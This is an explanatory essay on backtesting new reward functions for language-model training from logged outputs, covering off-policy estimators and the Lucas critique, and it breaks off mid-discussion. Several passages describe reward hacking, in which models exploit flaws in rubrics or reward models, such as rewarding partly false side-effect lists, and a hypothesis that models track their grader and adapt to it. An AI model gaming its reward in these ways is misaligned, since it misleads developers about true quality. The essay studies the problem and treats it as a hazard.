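# Testing a new reward function on logged behavior when agents will adapt to it

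## What a backtest of a reward function asks

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each output of an AI model. Companies that build language models use reward functions in the later stages of training. The model writes answers, the reward function scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Developers often revise their reward functions, and they want to know beforehand how each revision will change the model.

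A backtest estimates, from a log alone, what would happen under a new reward function. Many developers keep a log of the prompts, outputs and scores from when the old reward was in force, and they can score those outputs again with the new reward without training anything. The term comes from finance, where traders test a strategy on past prices. A small trader can assume that their own trades would barely have changed those prices, but a reward designer can't make a similar assumption about old outputs, because the old reward helped shape them and the new one will shape future outputs.

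### The training loop

The best-known form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. First, developers teach a pretrained model to answer questions by imitating examples. Then they collect preferences between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they train the answering model to score well with the reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose method became the standard, used roughly 10,000 examples for the imitation step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

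That final step is a loop, which I'll illustrate with an invented example. Suppose people ask a model about a medicine, and it can reply in three ways. Answer A is correct but names no side effects. Answer B is correct and names them. Answer C is a long, partly false list of side effects. The model gives A with probability 0.70, B with 0.25 and C with 0.05. A policy is the rule that gives each possible output a probability for each prompt, so these three probabilities are the model's policy for this prompt. The reference policy is the model before training on a new reward, and is usually also the source of the log. The trained policy is the model after that training.

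One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The model samples several answers to a prompt from its current policy. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, drew 16 per prompt. Sixteen draws from the medicine policy would give, on average, about eleven As, four Bs and a little less than one C.
2. The reward function gives each complete answer a single number.
3. The algorithm changes the model's parameters so that the answers with the better scores become likelier and the others less likely.
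4. The changed model produces the next batch, and the loop starts again.

Backtesting depends heavily on how far training can move a model from its old outputs. In the runs behind *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning on language models, training mostly made the model pick its better answers more often. The share of problems it solved on the first attempt rose by about two percentage points, while the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. If that pattern held everywhere, a large enough log would already contain most of the outputs a trained policy would produce, though in different proportions. But the pattern comes from runs at one scale, and *What Broke & Why* also credits reinforcement learning with reaching behavior that imitation could not.

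Most implementations also hold the model near its starting point. They do so with a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. For a prompt x and possible outputs y it is

KL = Σ π(y|x) · ln [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference policy and the sum runs over all outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If training moved the medicine probabilities from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the divergence would be about 0.1 nats. A policy that always gave B would be 1.4 nats away, and one that always gave C would be 3.0 nats away, since the reference policy so rarely gives C.

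Training then maximizes the average reward minus beta times the KL divergence. The smaller beta is, the further the model can move from the reference policy to increase its reward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) set beta at 0.0001 in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, so each nat of KL divergence subtracted 0.0001 points from the reward.

### Reward models, rubrics and verifiers

A reward model is trained on human or AI preferences to give outputs numerical scores. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that computes a score from a prompt and an answer. The standard training method assumes that the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores, through the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−difference)). An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should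 win 88%. Adding ten points to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

Such models tend to overfit to length, formatting and annotators' biases, as Gunjal and colleagues note, and they need many comparisons. A rubric is a more explicit alternative that lists weighted criteria for scoring an output. A verifier, usually a language model, judges whether the output meets each criterion.

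In the *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments, a language model used a reference answer to write between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt. In one version, "essential" criteria had a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3, and the reward was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. An answer that met one essential and one optional criterion but missed another essential one would get 1.3 out of 2.3, or 0.57. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that also allows criteria for faults, with credit for avoiding them.

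Rubrics are easier to read and correct than reward models, but they still only approximate the true quality the developer wants. A rubric may leave out something important, or the verifier may credit an answer for a criterion it does not meet. Nobody can observe true quality directly at scale, so experiments use a stand-in. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three leading models from different companies. Wolf and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, while the reward models they tested had 70 or 160 million.

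### Why developers change the reward

Developers often change a reward function because the model has found a flaw in it. Reward hacking is gaining reward by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the scoring rule from gaps in the training environment, such as software bugs, but says the boundary is fuzzy. Changing the reward function helps with flaws in the scoring rule but does little about a bug in the environment.

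Overoptimization is training on an imperfect reward past the point where true quality starts to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) classes it as a special case of reward hacking, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as a regime in which the true reward strictly decreases as the imperfect reward increases. Lambert points out that it differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model may score well on new prompts too, but the score no longer reflects what people wanted.

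OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of a flawed reward. From GPT-5.1 onward, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. Staff compared outputs that contained these words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. They found that a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality scored the outputs with the words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined, and OpenAI removed that reward. Checking how the reward scored existing outputs was enough to identify the problem, but would not have been enough to predict how far the habit would spread. The reward applied only to conversations with the Nerdy instructions, yet over training, mentions of the creatures increased at nearly the same relative rate in outputs produced without those instructions.

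Developers also change rewards that worked well at the start. A reward model learns from the reference policy's answers, but training then changes the kinds of answers the policy writes, so the reward model ends up scoring text unlike anything it learned from. Wolf and colleagues study the common remedy of collecting new preferences on the latest outputs, retraining the reward model and training the policy again.

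A fixed rubric can become less useful as the model changes. In *RARE* (2026), a study of models that write video scripts, more and more of the original criteria reached a point where all eight scripts in a batch had received full credit. A criterion that every answer meets no longer separates good answers from bad. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, note that fixed rubrics also miss needs that only emerge as the model changes. They therefore derive new criteria by comparing the current policy's answers with a reference policy's, and report gains of up to 8% over fixed rubrics.

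### Three questions, and who can adapt

A developer who re-scores a log may be after any of three things:

- Does the new reward rank old outputs better than the old reward did?
- What will a model do after training on the new reward?
- What will happen once people use that model?

A log is well suited to the question about ranking, because the outputs already exist and the developer needs only a trusted judgment of quality for a sample of them. Average scores under the old and new rewards can't be compared directly, because changing the reward changes the scale. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, warns that higher scores after a rubric changes may reflect the new standard rather than a real gain in ability. Comparing scores within pairs of answers avoids this problem. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that medical practitioners had approved, made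 an altered version of each, and counted how often a judge scored the approved one higher. Giving the judge a rubric raised that share for judges of every size, with the largest gains for small ones.

The same team trained models to see what they would do after training. On a benchmark of medical conversations, a model trained with rubrics scored 35.9%, against 23.9% for one whose reward was a plain rating from 1 to 10. Rubrics also did better on the pairs, which is encouraging, but nobody derived the 35.9% from the pairs.

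*RARE* compares two training runs started from the same checkpoint, one with the original rubric and one with a revised version. The run with the revised rubric led by 0.12 points after 5 steps and by 0.79 after 20. A backtest would have to work at the shared checkpoint, where there was only one policy and so no difference in behavior to measure.

The model in training is thus the first agent that can adapt to a reward. Ordinarily, it adapts only in the sense that training updates change its probabilities, whether or not it knows what the reward is. Some models may also form beliefs about their grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that reinforcement learning itself encourages this, because tracking the grader increases reward under almost any reward function. If so, a model could change its behavior as soon as it learned of a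 new rubric, before any training update.

Users and raters can also adapt, and they do so deliberately. People who start receiving long lists of side effects might ask different questions, stop reading at the third item or take their questions elsewhere. Raters, the people whose preferences train the reward model, might come to expect a list and mark down answers without one. The log contains what users asked and what raters preferred when the old model was answering. Treating those habits as fixed is an assumption, and people usually change their behavior when they face a new rule.

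### A rubric that agrees with true quality 79% of the time

In the medicine example, suppose the developer worries that too many answers leave out side effects, and writes a rubric that counts the side effects an answer mentions without checking whether they are true. Scores are raw points and can exceed 1. All the figures are invented.

| Answer | Probability in the log | True quality | New rubric |
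|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, no side effects named | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B: correct, side effects named | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C: long list, partly false | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The logged answers have an average true quality of 0.655, which a trained policy would have to beat.

To test the rubric, the developer draws two answers at random from the log and keeps the pair if the answers are of different kinds. The chance of drawing one A and one B, in either order, is 2 × 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.35. The chance is 0.07 for A and C and 0.025 for B and C, for a total of 0.445. B ranks above A on both the rubric and true quality. C ranks highest on the rubric but lowest on true quality, so the two disagree on every pair that includes C. The rubric therefore agrees with true quality on 0.35 / 0.445, or 79%, of the kept pairs.

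Whether to train on the rubric depends on how common C would become, which the 79% agreement figure doesn't measure. On the most common comparison in the log, the rubric rewards the answer that names side effects, as the developer intended. Every disagreement involves C, which is one answer in twenty. But the 79% weights each pair by how often the reference policy produces it, and training on the rubric will change those frequencies.

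## Re-scoring and reweighting logged outputs

A developer can make two calculations from a log. The simpler one, re-scoring, averages the new reward over all the stored outputs:

re-scored average = (1/n) Σ r_new(x_i, y_i),

where n is the number of logged outputs and y_i is the stored answer to prompt x_i. For the medicine log this gives 0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.325. The figure estimates what the old policy earns under the new rubric. That is the right number for a developer who only wants to grade or filter the outputs of a model that will stay as it is.

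The re-scored average is the wrong number for a developer who plans to train on the rubric. Suppose training would produce a policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.02, 0.40 and 0.58. It would average 1.27 on the rubric, almost four times the re-scored figure, while its average true quality would be 0.488, down from 0.655 in the log. Re-scoring misses both changes because it leaves the three answers in their old proportions. A developer who already knows the new proportions can correct for them by reweighting.

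### Importance weights

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would perform from outputs that another policy produced. Websites use it to judge a new way of choosing ads or articles before showing it to visitors. It gives each logged output an importance weight, which is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one:

w_i = π(y_i|x_i) / π_ref(y_i|x_i).

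The importance-sampling estimate of the new policy's average is then

V_IS = (1/n) Σ w_i r_i,

where r_i is whatever the developer wants to average, such as the new reward or a trusted judgment of true quality. A typical log of 1,000 medicine answers would look like this:

| Answer | Number in the log | Weight of each | Total weight | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 0.03 | 20 | 0.6 |
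| B | 250 | 1.6 | 400 | 0.9 |
| C | 50 | 11.6 | 580 | 0.2 |

The weighted average of true quality is (20 × 0.6 + 400 × 0.9 + 580 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.488, the correct value. With real logs, the estimate varies from one log to another, but it is right on average because multiplying by the weights cancels the old probabilities and leaves the new ones. This requires accurate probabilities for the logged outputs under both policies, and the old policy must have had some chance of giving every answer the new one might give.

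An estimate can be right on average and still be imprecise. The 50 Cs make up 5% of the log but carry 58% of the weight, so the result depends heavily on how many of them happen to turn up. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The effective sample size (ESS) in this example is 1,000² / 7,369, so the 1,000 logged answers carry roughly as much information as 136 answers from the new policy. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) explains that ESS is closely tied to the chi-square divergence between the two policies, which equals the variance of the weights. In a large log, ESS is about n divided by one plus that variance. The variance here is 6.4.

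A log with 60 Cs instead of 50 would not be unusual, and its weights would add up to about 1,111. The self-normalized estimator divides by this actual total instead of by n:

V_SN = Σ w_i r_i / Σ w_i.

The self-normalized estimate makes the same assumptions as the plain one, except that the weights need to be right only up to a common factor. It also suits reward models, whose scores have no fixed zero. If a developer added ten points to every score, the self-normalized estimate would rise by exactly ten, while the plain estimate would rise by 11.1 in the log with 60 Cs. The self-normalized estimate has a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

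Self-normalization does not always reduce the error. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, study an alternative that subtracts a constant from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards. They prove that, in large logs, this method with the best constant does at least as well as self-normalization. For true quality in 1,000 medicine answers, their formulas give standard errors of about 0.023 for the plain estimator, 0.026 for the self-normalized one and 0.015 for the alternative with the best constant. They still regard self-normalization as a stable default for very small logs.

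### Doubly robust estimation

A developer can also estimate the new policy's quality without weights. The direct method trains a predictor, r̂(x, y), on logged outputs whose quality is known, then averages its predictions over the answers the new policy would give. The estimate's accuracy depends on the predictor. If the predictor were right about A and B but scored the long lists in C as if they were thorough, at 0.5 instead of 0.2, the direct estimate for the new policy would be 0.662, slightly above the log's 0.655. The developer would then go ahead with a change that lowers quality.

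Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the predictor with the weights. For a policy that chooses among answers at random, as a language model does, their estimator takes the form

V_DR = (1/n) Σ [ r̂(x_i, π) + w_i (r_i − r̂(x_i, y_i)) ],

where r̂(x_i, π) is the predictor's average over the new policy's answers to prompt x_i. The part before the plus sign is the direct estimate. The rest is a correction, which compares the predictor with the known quality of each logged output and weights the difference.

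The estimator is right on average if either the predictor or the weights are right. If the predictor is right, the known qualities differ from its predictions only by noise that averages to zero for each kind of answer, so the correction also averages to zero, even if the weights are wrong. If the weights are right, the correction estimates the predictor's average error on the new policy's answers, and adding it cancels that error in the direct estimate.

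The medicine example shows all four cases. Suppose the faulty weights come from a log that records C's old probability as 0.10 instead of 0.05, so that its weight is 5.8 instead of 11.6. The estimator would then give, on average:

| | Correct weights | C's weight halved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictor | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| Predictor values C at 0.5 | 0.488 | 0.575 |

When the predictor and the weight are both wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors, so two moderate errors can still leave a small bias. C makes up 0.58 of the new policy's answers, the predictor is off by 0.3 and the weight by half, so the bias is 0.58 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.087, the gap between 0.575 and 0.488.

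Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets. They treated each possible label as an action, revealed the result for one randomly chosen label per example, and repeated this 500 times. The direct method was much more biased than the other two, and the doubly robust estimator had a smaller typical error than importance sampling. The test conditions were favorable, though, since each dataset had between 4 and 26 labels and the old policy had picked each label with equal and known probability.

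### Answers that never occur in the log

We now add an answer D, a table of the side effects of every medicine in the same class. The old policy never gives it. The new policy gives A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.02, 0.40, 0.28 and 0.30.

The log contains no D to weight. The importance-sampling estimate would average 0.428 however large the log was, as if D had a quality of zero. The self-normalized estimate would approach 0.611 as the log grew, as if D were as good as the average of the new policy's other answers. If D's true quality can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the new policy's real average could be anything from 0.428 to 0.728, which could be better or worse than the log's 0.655. No set of weights can show which, because the log would look the same whatever D's quality was. A doubly robust estimate would use the predictor's guess about D, with no data to correct it.

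*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that importance sampling misses exactly the reward that the new policy would earn on answers the old one never gave. It compares three remedies: forbidding such answers, extrapolating their rewards from similar cases, and considering only policies that rarely give them. The paper found the last remedy particularly effective. The KL penalty in RLHF works similarly.

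*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out that self-normalization can also inflate the estimate, because moving probability away from the logged data shrinks the total weight. In the medicine example, moving 0.30 of probability from C to D raises the self-normalized estimate from 0.488 to 0.611, whatever D is actually like.

### Why long text makes this worse

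A language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability. But nearly any particular long answer is so unlikely (one in a billion, for example) that a log of ordinary size will almost certainly not contain it.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Its importance weight is therefore a product of token ratios. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, show that if these ratios are independent, the variance of the weight is

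(1 + δ)^H − 1,

where H is the number of tokens and δ is the average chi-square divergence between the policies at each token. A δ of 0.01 would be a slight difference at any single token. Yet with that δ, 1,000 logged answers of 100 tokens would have an effective sample size of about 370, and 1,000 answers of 500 tokens would have one of about 7. At 1,000 tokens, a developer would need about 21,000 logged answers to match the information in one fresh answer.

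Part of the problem is that the weights depend on exact wording. Two versions of answer B that differ by one adjective may be equally useful to a patient, but each has its own probability.

The same problem arises during training. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) notes that the probabilities of whole responses vary too widely to use directly. One popular algorithm uses ratios for single tokens instead, and Zhang and colleagues show that this introduces bias because it ignores how likely each policy was to write the preceding text. Training can tolerate some bias because the policy usually changes only a little between batches, but a backtest has to account for the whole change from the reference policy to the trained policy in one step.

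### The exponential sample requirement

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number of logged samples needed for reweighting is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one. The training penalty limits this same divergence.

| KL divergence | Logged outputs needed, roughly |
|---|---|
| 2 nats | 7 |
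| 5 nats | 150 |
| 10 nats | 22,000 |

Each extra nat of KL divergence multiplies the number of outputs required by 2.7. KL divergence accumulates over tokens, so an average of 0.005 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 1,000-token answer. If r_i is a human judgment of true quality, someone also has to judge every output that the estimate uses. At 10 nats, that means judging 22,000 answers.

The average error is small when the log is much larger than the threshold, but with a much smaller log, even the simplest estimate, in which every reward equals 1 and the answer should be 1, will probably come out too low. A similar result holds for the self-normalized estimator. The threshold is sharp only if the logarithm of the weight stays close to its average under the new policy, which Chatterjee and Diaconis say is fairly common in large systems. The table shows the log sizes at which estimates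 start to become usable, and a precise estimate could take a log many times larger. One term in the proved error bound falls only as e^(−t/4) when the log is e^t times the threshold, so cutting that term to a tenth takes a log 10,000 times as large. The bound may be looser than necessary, since Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to optimize it.

The threshold is different for estimating how often the new policy would give a rare kind of answer, such as dangerous advice. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) bases it on the divergence between the new policy restricted to those answers and the log. Restricted to C, the medicine policy is 3.0 nats from the log, so the threshold is the exponential of 3.0, or about 20 logged answers, which is also the average number needed to find one C.

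A log that is too small can also look adequate. In one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, the old policy in effect tosses 100 fair coins and the new one tosses 100 coins that land heads 70% of the time. The divergence is 8.2 nats, so the threshold is about 3,700 samples. The estimated standard deviation was fairly small from the start, even at sample sizes where the reweighted estimate was still badly wrong.

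The same thing can happen with medicine answers. A log of 20 answers has a 36% chance of containing no C. If it held 15 As and 5 Bs, the self-normalized estimate of the new policy's quality would be 0.88, with an apparent standard error of less than 0.01. The true value is 0.488, but the C answers that would have exposed the error are missing from the log.

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest calculating the largest weight as a share of the total, averaging that share over repeated samples, and trusting the estimate only if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. In the log of 1,000 medicine answers the largest share is 0.0116, so it would narrowly fail. They also give an example in which the check passes even though the estimate is wrong, again because a rare but important outcome hasn't yet occurred.

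### Tests on real language-model outputs

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested these methods on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The logged responses came from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They estimated the quality of five policies: the logging model, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, a deliberately unhelpful version, and a larger model. They used GPT-5's scores as a proxy for true quality.

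The identical copy of the logging policy had an effective sample size of 26%, when it should have had 100%. Landesberg and Narayan had computed the probabilities of the stored answers afterwards, and they suspect that mismatched tokenization and inconsistent results from the model provider's interface caused the shortfall. For the three policies that differed from the logging policy, the effective sample size was below 1%. The self-normalized estimator ranked 38% of policy pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

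Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but accuracy reached only 47%. Smoothing makes the weights more even but doesn't add the missing answers. Only 19% to 49% of the logged answers were typical of what the differing policies would write. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on a log when this share is below 70%.

They had much more success with fresh outputs. They generated new answers from each policy, scored them with a cheap judge, and calibrated that judge against a small sample of GPT-5's scores. This ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly. A doubly robust estimator that added the weighted log got 94.1%, so the log didn't help. If the new policy already exists and is safe to run, sampling from it is the better choice. Even then, a judge calibrated on old outputs can fail on new ones. Theirs overrated the unhelpful policy by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale.

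Some newer methods compare answers by meaning rather than exact wording. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives more weight to logged answers close to the new policy's answers. It then uses the weighted log to correct the scores of several small judge models. With GPT-4 as the new policy, its estimate of how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers was off by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.414 for importance sampling with probability ratios estimated by a classifier and 0.088 for a doubly robust estimator.

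This is an improvement, but the method assumes that judges make similar errors on answers with similar meanings. Reward hacking could break that assumption. Answers B and C both list side effects of the same medicine, so they might count as similar in meaning, although one is true and the other is partly false.

Another option is to weight something smaller than the full text. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates only a coaching model's choice of tool and style, and caps the weights at 50. At most 0.29% of them reached the cap. This method works for changes in how often the coach uses each style, but would miss changes in what it writes within a style. For agents that act over many steps, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a simulator on the log and runs the new agent inside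 it. This removes the need for weights, but the estimate is only as accurate as the simulator.

### What every estimator holds fixed

All of these methods take the new policy as given. The medicine example gave the probabilities 0.02, 0.40 and 0.58 without deriving them. A developer who has only a new rubric has to calculate the new policy's probabilities from the reward and the training method, or find them by training.

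The methods also assume that the world around the model stays the same. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) assumes that contexts come from one fixed distribution and that the distribution of rewards for a given context and action does not change over time. In the medicine example, the contexts are the patients' questions and the actions are the answers. The methods therefore assume that patients will keep asking the same questions in the same proportions, and will value a long list of side effects as they did when only one answer in twenty included such a list.

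The first condition fails if people change what they reveal about themselves to get a better result, or if advertisers change their bids after a website changes its auction. The second fails if raters' standards shift as they get used to long lists. A larger log does not help with either problem, since all of it dates from before the change.

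## The Lucas critique: why past relations can fail under a new rule

Governments, like reward designers, often have to judge a new rule from records made under an old one. By the 1970s, economists did this with large econometric models, which are sets of equations fitted to past data such as incomes, prices and investment. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that simulations with these models could not show what a different policy would do, even if the models forecast the next few quarters well. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

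### Decision rules inside the equations

The models had the form

y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t) ),

where y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, x(t) is whatever the government sets, such as a tax rate, ε(t) is a random shock, and θ is a list of numbers that economists estimate from past data. To evaluate a policy, they put a new path for x into the equation, left θ alone and calculated y.

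Lucas objected that θ describes how people make decisions. A household's spending depends on the income it expects, and a firm's investment depends on the taxes it expects. These expectations depend on how the government usually behaves. If λ stands for the parameters of the government's rule, then θ depends on λ and should be written θ(λ). A new rule changes both the path of x and the way people respond to x, but the usual simulations included only the change in x.

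The models can still forecast well in the short run. Lucas pointed out that forecasters refitted their equations often and adjusted them after a run of errors. If θ drifts slowly, these habits keep next quarter's forecast accurate. But forecasters cannot make such corrections when they simulate a new policy over many years, so a good forecasting record is little evidence that the simulation is accurate.

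The error can be large. The economists Hall and Jorgenson had estimated how tax credits affect investment by assuming that firms would treat each change as permanent. But governments often use these credits as temporary measures to fight recessions, and a firm that expects a credit to end soon has a reason to buy machines now. Lucas considered a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one. With a 14% cost of capital and 15% annual depreciation, introducing it would raise firms' desired stock of machines by about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-change calculation implied. Lucas thought more realistic delays in investment would lower this ratio somewhat.

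### The Phillips curve

The best-known case is the Phillips curve, a relation in past data between high inflation and low unemployment. Most of the large models included some version of it, so in simulations a government could get permanently lower unemployment and higher output by accepting permanently higher inflation.

Lucas showed how the relation could be real in the data and still useless for this purpose. In his model, sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises, the cause may be stronger demand for that product, which makes it worth producing more. It may also be general inflation, which doesn't. Sellers have to guess, and they base the guess on past inflation. Output therefore rises above its trend only when inflation is higher than they expected:

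output above trend = s × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose s is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2%, which is also what sellers expect. An economist who fits a line to the data will find that output above trend equals 0.5 × inflation − 1. The line may fit well for decades. If the government now plans for 6% inflation every year, the equation predicts output 2% above trend every year. But sellers will come to expect 6%, the −1 in the equation will become −3, and output will return to trend.

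The slope can change too. In Lucas's model, s depends on how much of the variation in prices comes from particular products and how much from the general price level. If inflation becomes more erratic, sellers attribute more of any price rise to inflation, and s falls. Lucas noted that fitted Phillips curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation then under way, but had missed the unfavorable shift in the curve that followed.

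Lucas did not regard the argument as new. He credited Frank Knight, John Muth and Milton Friedman, and wrote that Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen had anticipated most of his criticisms. Trygve Haavelmo made a similar point in 1944 using the example of a car. A driver can learn exactly how speed depends on the throttle on a flat road, but the relation stops holding when the road or the engine changes. In 1953 Marschak added that the knowledge a decision requires depends on what will change. A firm can use past profits to choose its output while its tax stays the same, but if the tax changes, it needs to know more about demand and costs.

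### The critique in two equations

Marcellino and Salmon (2002), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, give a standard short version of the argument:

y(t+1) = γ × E[x(t+1)] + ε(t+1)

x(t+1) = λ × x(t) + v(t+1)

Let x be the amount by which a hiring subsidy exceeds its usual level, and y the number of extra workers that firms hire. In the top equation, γ measures how strongly firms' hiring responds to the subsidy they expect next year. In the bottom equation, a fraction λ of any increase in the subsidy persists into the following year. The terms ε and v are random shocks.

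Firms that know the rule expect next year's subsidy to be λ × x(t). Putting this into the top equation gives

y(t+1) = γλ × x(t) + ε(t+1).

Someone who compares hiring with the previous year's subsidy can therefore estimate only the product γλ. If γ is 2 and λ is 0.9, the estimated effect is 1.8. If the government then switches to short-lived subsidies, with a λ of 0.3, the effect falls to 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and a backtest that still uses 1.8 overstates it by a factor of three. More data from the old rule would make the estimate of 1.8 more precise but would not correct this error.

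One way to recover γ is to use a model of expectations. The subsidy's history shows that λ was 0.9, so an economist who assumes that firms forecast the subsidy correctly can divide 1.8 by 0.9 to get 2, and then predict an effect of 0.6 under the new rule. But the economist can't test this assumption with the old data, because the records would look the same if firms never looked ahead and responded only to the current subsidy, with a strength of 1.8. In that case, the effect under the new rule would still be 1.8.

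The other way is to find data from a second regime, a period with a different rule. Suppose λ was 0.6 in an earlier decade. Firms that look ahead would then have shown an effect of 1.2, while firms that respond only to the current subsidy would have shown 1.8. If the earlier data give 1.2, the effect rose by 0.6 when λ rose by 0.3, so γ is 2. Extending the same line to a λ of 0.3 gives an effect of 0.6. But data from two regimes aren't enough to confirm that the relation is a straight line, and 0.3 is well outside the range they cover.

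### Structural for which changes?

In this example γ is a structural parameter, because it stays at 2 when λ changes. In 1962 Leonid Hurwicz pointed out that a parameter is structural only relative to a class of changes. A law that made it expensive to dismiss workers might well change γ, since firms would become more cautious about hiring. The 1.8 is still good enough to predict the effect of one more subsidy under the old rule, because that leaves λ unchanged.

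The same question applies to every number a developer takes from a log. In the medicine example, 5% of the logged answers were long, partly false lists of side effects. That share is not structural for a change of reward, because training on the new reward is meant to change such shares. The reference policy is structural for changes of reward as long as training starts from the same model, and how hard it is for people to change their behavior may be too. A rater's liking for side-effect lists might stay the same after a small change in a rubric's weights, but not after a change that puts a list in every answer. Before using such a number, the developer has to say which range of new rewards it should hold for.

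### How much the critique has mattered in practice

The critique shows that old relations can change under a new policy, but not by how much, and some economists doubt that they must change at all. Marcellino and Salmon argue that fully rational people would have considered possible policy changes from the start, so their existing decision rules would already include a response to the new policy. People might also choose rules that work acceptably under many policies, and so have no need to revise them when the policy changes. Engineers do this when they design a controller for a machine they can't model exactly. Whether people behave in either way is an empirical question.

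Many economists responded to Lucas by building models from "deep" parameters, such as households' preferences, and giving the people in the models explicit expectations about the future. *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) tested whether such models were more stable, using quarterly US data from 1966 to 1997. The Federal Reserve changed how it set interest rates during that period, most clearly in October 1979.

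Estrella and Fuhrer compared three small models of inflation, output and interest rates. In the backward-looking model, inflation and output depend only on past values. In the basic forward-looking model, they depend on what people rationally expect, according to equations that other economists had derived from optimal behavior. The third model added persistent shocks to the forward-looking one. Estrella and Fuhrer fitted each model to the data up to 1979 and examined its predictions for later quarters. They also tested whether the inflation and output equations had changed, either in 1979 or at whatever date showed the strongest sign of a break. In the table, a low p-value is evidence that the equations changed.

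| Model | Correlation of predicted and actual inflation after 1979 | p-value for a break in 1979 | p-value for a break at an unknown date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.019 |
| Forward-looking | −0.90 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Forward-looking, persistent shocks | 0.64 | 0.0015 | below 0.001 |

The model most exposed to the critique was the most stable of the three, though the test with an unknown break date found some instability in it too. The result for the model with persistent shocks is less certain than the table suggests, because its p-value for a break in 1979 rose to 0.11 when Estrella and Fuhrer allowed for the small sample. The basic forward-looking model fitted badly even before 1979, so it may have failed because it described people's behavior wrongly. Structural parameters may still exist, but deriving an equation from optimal behavior doesn't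 guarantee finding them. Estrella and Fuhrer recommend testing every model for stability before using it to evaluate policy. They add that a model that stayed stable through past changes could still fail after a new kind of change.

The backward-looking equations had held up well even as the Federal Reserve changed its behavior, and this remained puzzling. In one set of estimates, the central bank raised interest rates by 0.81 points for each point of inflation between 1960 and 1979, and by 1.53 points between 1987 and 1997. To look for an explanation, Rudebusch (2002) simulated economies in which the critique was true by construction, in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*.

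People in most of these economies had rational expectations about the future. Each simulation ran for 120 quarters under one interest-rate rule and then 120 under another, with rule changes about as large as the historical ones. Everyone recognized and believed the new rule immediately. Rudebusch then fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data and tested for a break at the date the rule changed. He did this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and rules.

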